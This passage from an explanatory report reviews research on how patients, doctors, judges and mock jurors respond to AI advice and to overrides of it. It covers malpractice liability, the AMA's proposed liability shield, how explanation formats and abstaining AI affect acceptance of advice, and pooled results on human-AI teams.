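| Who judged | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI's advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI's advice |
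|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In 2020, the AI's backing raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, while choosing the standard dose raised it by only 0.68. A doctor who gave the standard dose against the AI's advice was rated slightly lower than one who gave five times as much on the AI's advice. In 2023, the AI's backing still raised US adults' ratings, but by only 0.42 points, about a third as much, and they no longer rated those two doctors significantly differently. Slightly different wording of the question may explain part of the drop.

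Tobia and colleagues present their result as good news for medical AI, since the law may encourage doctors to use it, while Bernstein and colleagues treat theirs as a warning. Both found that people blame a doctor more for an error made against an AI's advice. Tobia and colleagues infer from the harm that the AI was wrong when the doctor accepted its advice and right when the doctor rejected it. On that reading, participants punished under-reliance more than over-reliance, whereas the concern in *Loomis* and the EU's AI Act is over-reliance.

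Every version of the treatment experiments included an AI, so they can't show whether a doctor is safer using one. The *NEJM AI* study also tested a version without an AI, and the radiologist was worse off if she used an AI and rejected a correct flag than if she used none.

### What a written case leaves out

Participants in these experiments read a short case and answered alone, whereas real jurors would hear opposing experts argue about how far a doctor should trust the software, and then deliberate together. If 73% of participants side against the doctor, the doctor's chance of losing at trial could be higher than 73%, because a majority that large might persuade the other jurors.

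Most radiology lawsuits never reach trial, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* points out. The experiments can still be informative about settlements, since both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind. But the experiments start with a patient who has already been harmed and has sued, so they don't measure how often either happens. A doctor who is confident that the AI is wrong may lower her legal risk by rejecting its advice, because the patient is then less likely to be harmed.

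Researchers also have few real verdicts to check the results against. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that there are few legal precedents on AI and malpractice in fields like radiology.

### Patients who hear two opinions

Most overrides never lead to a lawsuit, but patients may still hear about them. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025) asked 1,606 US adults to imagine receiving the results of a lung cancer screening scan. In the versions where the AI and the clinician disagreed, one found a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and advised another scan in six months, while the other found a 9 mm nodule with a 5–15% risk and advised more imaging immediately.

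Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist's recommendation on a six-point scale. Agreement averaged 4.01 when she advised less testing than the AI, and between 4.55 and 4.63 when she advised more testing, agreed with the AI or worked without one. Participants were also less willing to recommend the radiologist who advised less testing to family and friends. Even those who generally prefer to avoid medical care did not significantly favour her recommendation.

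No one in this experiment was harmed, and participants did not learn who was right. They seem to have objected more to the risk of a missed cancer than to disagreement with a machine.

Patients also care about how a doctor uses the advice. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in Germany, with 489 and 570 people who imagined four visits to an eye doctor. In the first, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features of the image and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. In the second, trust was again lower when the AI suggested a diagnosis, but only when the doctor looked at the image and the suggestion together instead of assessing the image first.

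The differences are small, and neither experiment found a significant effect on people's willingness to follow the doctor's advice. The stories didn't say whether the doctor and the AI agreed. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion from the AI would sway the doctor. Patients thus seem to want a doctor who thinks independently, but they lose confidence in her if she recommends less testing than the AI did.

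### How blame can produce needless tests

Suppose a radiologist has looked again at 1,000 flagged scans and thinks each has a 1% chance of showing real disease. Ordering follow-up for all of them would catch 10 cases and put 990 healthy patients through needless tests. If missing a case is 50 times as bad for a patient as a needless test, dismissing the flags does as much harm as 500 needless tests and avoids 990, so she should dismiss them.

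Now suppose she also fears being sued, in proportion to the share of mock jurors who side with the patient. That share was 49% when jurors learned the AI's error rate. If jurors in her case would learn it too, suppose the fear adds 40 units to each missed case. Ten missed cases then weigh 900 units, less than the 990 she avoids by dismissing the flags, so she still dismisses them. If jurors would not learn the error rate, the share is 73% and the fear adds about 60 units per missed case. Ten missed cases then weigh 1,100 units, so she orders all the tests.

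Her override rate has fallen from 100% to zero, and her patients are worse off. Baird makes a similar argument in Penn State's account of the follow-up study, saying that radiologists are penalized so heavily for wrongly contradicting an AI that going along with it is safer for them, and that patients then face anxiety and extra tests.

The same pressure would help where doctors mostly reject correct advice, as the endoscopists judging Barrett's oesophagus did. But fear of a lawsuit doesn't help a doctor tell a true flag from a false one. The legal pressure also changes when the AI finds nothing. In the brain-bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI, but only 34% did when the AI had also missed the bleed and they knew its all-clears were rarely wrong. A radiologist who expects that protection from liability has less reason to check scans carefully after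 the AI has cleared them.

None of these experiments measured whether doctors change their decisions for legal reasons. In the PRAIM screening study, German radiologists rejected more than half of the AI's safety-net alerts, so any legal pressure to accept them was far from overwhelming.

### Who should pay for an AI's mistake

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The AMA would hold manufacturers and vendors responsible instead. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required doctors to use the product. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose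 their products' limitations and performance data.

The AMA's best argument concerns errors that a doctor can't detect. An AI may make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check what went into it. Vendors can also use the doctor's final say to protect themselves. In an Alabama case over a patient's death, the developer of a heart-screening tool escaped liability because its licence left medical decisions to doctors. A framework the AMA issued in October still leaves doctors with part of the liability, but divides the rest between developers and health systems and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

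One objection is that a shield would weaken a doctor's reason to check the AI. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models a doctor who can either quickly confirm an AI's diagnosis or make her own. She makes her own when

s × L × (h − a) > e,

where s is her share of the loss from an error, L is the size of the loss, h and a are the accuracy of her own diagnosis and of a quick confirmation, and e is the extra effort. With Xiao's assumed values of 2,000 for L, 95% for h, 90% for a and 60 for e, she takes the trouble only if she bears more than 60% of the loss. A full shield sets s to zero, so she always confirms. The argument fails if the AI is more accurate than she is, since her own diagnosis would then add errors.

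In this model, a doctor is equally liable for every error, whether or not she followed the AI. A liability shield that covered only harm caused by the AI, however, would protect a doctor who accepted wrong advice but not one who rejected correct advice. The jury experiments suggest that the second doctor already faces more blame, so such a law could make accepting every flag the safest course for the doctor.

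The shield also fits poorly with the AMA's own policy, adopted at its 2026 annual meeting, that AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight. That oversight means less if physicians aren't accountable for it. This objection is weakest where a hospital requires the tool and the doctor can't inspect its inputs. The shield could also hurt patients, because proving a fault in an opaque model may be harder than showing that a doctor ignored a symptom.

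The AMA's demand for performance data could reduce the penalty for justified overrides without shielding anyone from liability. A radiologist's lawyer could then tell the jury how often the AI's flags are false. In the brain-bleed experiment, giving participants that information cut the share siding with the patient from 73% to 49%. Companies may resist some of the work needed to produce such figures. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the US Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

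## Changes to how advice is given, and what experiments found

Liability rules affect what a doctor risks by rejecting an AI's advice. Hospitals, courts and software companies can also change the advice itself or when it appears. This may lead people to accept more advice without making better decisions, because they may accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

Suppose that a change raises people's accuracy by g percentage points in cases where the tool is right and lowers it by l points where the tool is wrong. If the tool is right in a share p of all cases, overall accuracy changes by

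p × g − (1 − p) × l.

If a change in how advice is given raises people's accuracy by 5 points on cases where the tool is right and lowers it by 10 points on cases where the tool is wrong, its overall effect depends on how often the tool is right. Overall accuracy rises by two points when the tool is right 80% of the time, but falls by one point when it is right 60% of the time. People accept more advice in both situations.

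### Letting people adjust a forecast

In the experiments that introduced the term "algorithm aversion", people had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or rely on their own. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, let some participants modify the model's forecasts. Across three studies with money at stake, people were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect model if they could modify its forecasts, even only slightly. The paper also reports that they forecast better as a result.

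People who are allowed to adjust a model's forecasts only slightly can do better than they would alone, even if they adjust badly. Suppose a model's forecasts of students' ranks miss by 20 percentiles on average, and a person's own forecasts miss by 30. If she can move each of the model's forecasts by at most five percentiles, her average miss can't exceed 25, even if she moves every forecast in the wrong direction.

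A tight limit also blocks useful corrections. In Meehl's broken leg example, lowering the forecast from 90% to 85% would hardly help.

Small adjustments are harder to arrange when the decision is yes or no. A court could let judges move a risk score by one point before a fixed rule turns it into a recommendation. In the large city where the tool recommends detention only for a 6, a judge could then release a defendant with a 6 or detain one with a 5, but could not detain one with a 2. This would prevent many poor detentions, but also some good ones, such as that of a low-scoring defendant who has told the police he will flee. Judges might also resent losing some of the control they have now, whereas participants in the forecasting studies gained some control over a model.

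### Explanations for lay people and doctors

Explaining advice could help people accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with lay people and primary care physicians diagnosing skin conditions. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

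The 623 lay people each judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or an ordinary mole. They judged every photograph with and without an AI, which was right on ten of the 12. One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level. The others also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation in words from a language model. The table gives the 2025 version's figures, in percentage points.

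| What lay people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Explanation in words | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations in words made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with a bare answer, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. By the formula above, they improve on a bare answer only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the explanations did better than a bare answer overall, although the overall differences between the four groups could be due to chance. The extra harm they caused when the AI was wrong was statistically significant.

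The form of an explanation seems to have mattered more than its quality. When the AI was right, lay people found explanations in words more convincing than heat maps or similar images, especially when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. Most of the overall improvement was in judging ordinary moles, so the AI mainly reduced false alarms.

The 153 physicians had the harder task of naming up to three possible diseases for each photograph. Working alone, they put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. With the AI's help they did so in about 33%, and its mistakes hardly affected their accuracy. They gained about 26 percentage points from the AI's answer alone and 18 from an explanation in words, a difference that could be due to chance. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians check an explanation against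 their training, while lay people use it to form an opinion.

The physicians' resistance to wrong advice is less impressive than it sounds, because doctors who are right 11.5% of the time can't become much less accurate. They also wasted a lot of good advice. The AI was right in about 80% of these cases, so if they had copied it, they would have put the right disease first more than twice as often. They listed the right disease among their three answers about 60% of the time, which suggests that many noted the AI's suggestion but ranked it below their own.

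Explanations in words did make the physicians' confidence match their accuracy better than it did without AI, even when the AI was wrong. Martin's analysis of the chest X-ray experiment suggests that this may be valuable, since radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy well gained more from AI.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found that explanations improved specialists' accuracy. Seventy-six dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations. The score is the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless spots they cleared. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved and 20 did worse.

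In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians and found similarly mixed results. Of the 13 studies that tested whether explanations improved performance, five found that they did, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. One of the six was a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues on diagnosing hospital patients, in which wrong AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy. In three of the reviewed studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. In two others, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained a wrong answer, which is the effect designers want.

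The review also describes an experiment in which clinicians agreed with an AI more often when its advice was worded as an instruction than when it was worded as a neutral description of the situation. Similarly, Kentucky's judges became more lenient when the state added a recommendation to an existing score.

### Explanations that change the advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Asking a language model to explain itself can change its answer, so it is hard to tell whether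 the radiologists benefited from the reasoning or from better advice.

| Form of GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong | Gain over working without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| List of five | 65% for its first answer | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

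Where the table gives a range, agreement differed depending on whether the explanation was sound or faulty. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice GPT-4's errors. In support of this, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses agreed with wrong answers at least twice as often as those who saw the reasoning. The researchers suggest that such a list can seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis that isn't on it.

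The comparison with the single diagnosis supports their conclusion less well. Radiologists shown a single diagnosis and those shown step-by-step reasoning agreed with wrong answers about equally often, yet the step-by-step group was 7.2 percentage points more accurate. Part of that advantage probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 diagnosed one more case in 20 correctly when it reasoned step by step. If everyone in the step-by-step group got that case right and nobody in the other group did, that alone would create a five-point gap.

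The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways, with conflicting results. Step-by-step reasoning still did better when they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's output was correct, but it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where all three forms were equally right or equally wrong. The second analysis left out the cases where the form made the most difference. GPT-4 alone also outperformed every group of radiologists, so even those given the most helpful form would have done better by copying its answers.

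### Judges and hypothetical defendants

A simpler way to explain a risk score is to show how the recommendation would change if one fact about the defendant were different. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For example, it might show that a defendant would have been rated low-risk without one old conviction. The judge might then ask what the conviction was for, and discount it if the offence was minor.

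In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) tried such explanations on eight sitting judges in two US states. All came from districts that used the Public Safety Assessment, the tool in the Dane County trial. The researchers invented defendants based on real cases from Iowa. Each judge read a defendant's details and the tool's recommendation, thought aloud and made a decision. The researchers then showed the judge which changes to a single fact would have changed the recommendation, and asked whether the judge wanted to revise the decision.

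Although the judges had completed a tutorial and answered practice questions, they at first mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. Once they understood, they ignored the changes, saying they had to decide about the actual person. So the researchers coached the last four judges on what the information meant and how to use it, but those judges ignored it too. The explanations seem to have affected neither how much advice the judges accepted nor what they decided. Because the defendants were invented, the study can't show whether ignoring the explanations made any decision worse.

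The researchers think legal training may explain the reaction. Judges often ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, which is a question about the case, while these explanations are about the formula. The judges' reactions were strikingly consistent, but eight judges are too few to show how common the reaction is.

The result matters for Slobogin and Stevenson's argument that judges need to know how much a young offender's age raised his score. A counterfactual explanation could show this by giving the recommendation for an otherwise identical man of 40, but these judges would probably have objected that the defendant was not 40. A statement that his age added 13 points might work better because it describes the actual defendant, but Yacoby and colleagues didn't test that.

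### Forming an opinion before seeing the advice

Many designers hope that people will judge advice more carefully if they form their own opinion first, as the radiologists in PRAIM did before a safety-net alert appeared.

Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters if people see an AI's answer before or after making their own diagnosis. Half of their participants diagnosed each image alone and then again with the AI. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered with the answer hidden. The order made no clear difference to final accuracy. The gaps, about half a percentage point among lay people and two points among physicians, could both be due to chance.

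According to the study's abstract, seeing the AI's advice first led to worse results when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy was about the same, so seeing the advice first presumably helped somewhat when the AI was right.

The researchers also counted "deferential" participants, those who were right only on images that the AI got right. This group was larger when the AI's advice came first, by an average of 8 percentage points among lay people, which could be due to chance, and by 19 points among physicians who saw explanations in words.

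The measure is crude because each participant saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. Someone who lacked the skill to diagnose those images would count as deferential even if she had never looked at the AI's answer. This weakens the study's finding that deferential people were less accurate on their own, since less skilled people are more likely to be counted as deferential. It matters less for the comparison of orders, because random assignment should have spread skill evenly between them.

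Other evidence doesn't support having clinicians decide before they see the advice either. Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians in it performed better when they saw the AI's advice before making their own assessment. In the joint-reasoning trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about as well as those who saw it second. Doctors who know that advice is coming may also put less effort into their first answer, as some may have done in the kidney disease trial.

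Asking doctors for their opinion before showing them the tool's advice also leaves a record of the cases where they disagreed with it. A hospital needs this record to work out whether its doctors' overrides do harm. Mock jurors were also more forgiving of a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

### Giving advice less often

Another possible remedy, given alert fatigue, is to offer less advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested whether people accept more advice from an AI that sometimes offers none. Their 455 online participants made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Each time, they gave an answer, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer. One group received advice every time. The other group had read that the AI would advise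 when its input was likely to help, and on two of the eight decisions they saw only "No advice available."

The researchers chose those two decisions at random, and the AI's advice was always right, so they could measure how people react to a selective adviser without differences in accuracy affecting the result. They compared the groups on the last two decisions, when everyone received advice.

| Participants | Accepted advice from the constant AI | Accepted advice from the selective AI |
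|---|---|---|
| Rated their own financial skills highly | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The drop among the other participants could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. This difference depended on how skilled people thought they were, and their actual accuracy did not predict it.

The selective AI seems to have kept confident people considering its advice rather than made them more receptive to it. Before it began withholding advice, confident people in both groups accepted the AI's correction about 57–61% of the time when their first answer was wrong. Afterwards, acceptance fell to 41% with the constant AI but was 67% with the selective one. In an exploratory analysis, the selective AI also appeared to raise confident participants' final accuracy relative to that of other participants.

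Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect to reduced mental effort, because confident participants reported less effort with the selective AI. But they estimate that this reduction explains only about two of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. The constant AI may also have annoyed people. On two decisions, it recommended a different option even to participants who had already chosen a good one, while the selective AI gave no advice on the matching decisions. But confident participants who faced more disagreement were no less likely to accept advice later, which is evidence against this explanation.

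Doctors and judges are often confident in their own skills, so the finding could apply to them, but they differ in many other ways from people making imaginary financial choices. Hospital software would also withhold advice when it was unsure, instead of at random. That could make the remaining advice more accurate, but a doctor who sees no sepsis alert, for example, may conclude that her patient is safe when the software had too little information to tell.

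### Advising only where it will help

Designers can have a tool withhold advice for reasons other than uncertainty. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that designers should also consider what the person would do without the advice. Designers usually have a tool recommend the action that would be best if the tool decided alone. But a recommendation has an effect only when it changes someone's decision, and those cases may differ from the rest.

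McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation can move a person only towards the action it recommends. A recommendation to treat then affects only patients whom the doctor would otherwise have left untreated, and only if she follows it. Compared with giving no recommendation, its value is

(chance that it changes her decision) × (average benefit of treatment for the patients whose treatment it changes).

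Suppose the records of 100 patients look identical to a tool, and 60 of them need a drug. The doctor has examined the patients and knows more than the records show. Without the tool, she treats 50, of whom 48 need the drug, and leaves 50 untreated, of whom 12 need it. Because most of the 100 need the drug, the tool recommends it for all of them. The doctor follows this advice for half of the patients she would have left untreated, chosen roughly at random. Of these 25, 6 need the drug and 19 do not.

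| What the tool does | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Makes no recommendation | 86 |
| Recommends the drug for everyone, and the doctor follows it in 25 more cases | 73 |
| Decides alone and treats everyone | 60 |

The recommendation is right for most of the patients but wrong for most of those whose treatment it changes. The doctor makes 13 fewer correct decisions with it, and would make even fewer if she were persuaded to accept more of it. If she had tended to overlook patients who needed the drug, the same recommendation could have helped. McLaughlin and Spiess therefore propose that a tool should learn from people's mistakes and give advice where they are likely to err. The person still makes every decision, unlike in the proposal to give some chest X-rays to the AI alone.

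In an online experiment, participants each made 25 imaginary hiring decisions using a randomly assigned recommendation algorithm. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow its advice only when they were unsure. With this algorithm, they made better decisions than people without help, and better decisions than the best algorithm did on its own.

The method would be harder to use in a courtroom. Designers need to know which decisions people get wrong without the tool, but the selective labels problem prevents them from knowing this for detained defendants. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider randomizing the recommendations and learning from the results, which resembles what Dane County did with its printouts.

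Records from before a tool was introduced may also be a poor guide to what people do when the tool makes no recommendation. Virginia's judges, for example, seem to have taken the lack of a recommendation as advice to be harsher.

### What pooled experiments found

A person and an AI together can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore compared each combination with whichever of the two did better alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields.

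Differences are given as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of individual scores. On average, people and AI together scored 0.23 below whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below), a small but statistically significant loss. They scored 0.64 above people working alone. So AI advice usually helped people, but using only the better of the two would usually have helped more. The medical trials described earlier, such as the one on eardrums, mostly fit this pattern.

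The comparison is demanding because it may be unclear in advance whether the people or the AI will do better, and choosing the winner afterwards favours whichever was lucky in that experiment. The results also varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any particular tool.

Much of the variation depended on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI outperformed the people, the combination scored 0.54 below the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used equally accurate AI on different tasks:

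| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why the ear specialists lost fewer correct diagnoses by rejecting advice than the junior residents did. Another, simpler reason is that when the AI is far more accurate than the person, most of the person's overrides will be wrong unless they are very selective, while a weaker AI can still help a skilled person by catching an occasional mistake.

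Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together, and concluded that researchers may want to spend less effort on them. That conclusion seems too strong for explanations. The pooled analysis mostly compares different experiments, which vary in many other ways, and an average near zero can result from large effects in opposite directions, such as those Xu and colleagues found among lay people.

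There is little evidence on confidence displays in medicine, and Jackson and colleagues' review includes only two studies of them. In one, showing clinicians how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when the AI appeared highly certain, perhaps because they stopped checking its answers.

The pooled experiments also predate most trials of language models as medical advisers. Jackson and colleagues' review covers research up to May 2025, but only three of its 45 studies used language models, and only two took place in real clinical settings.

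In more than 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, the AI advised and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Those combinations did better than either alone by an average of 0.22, but with so few experiments the gain could easily be due to chance.
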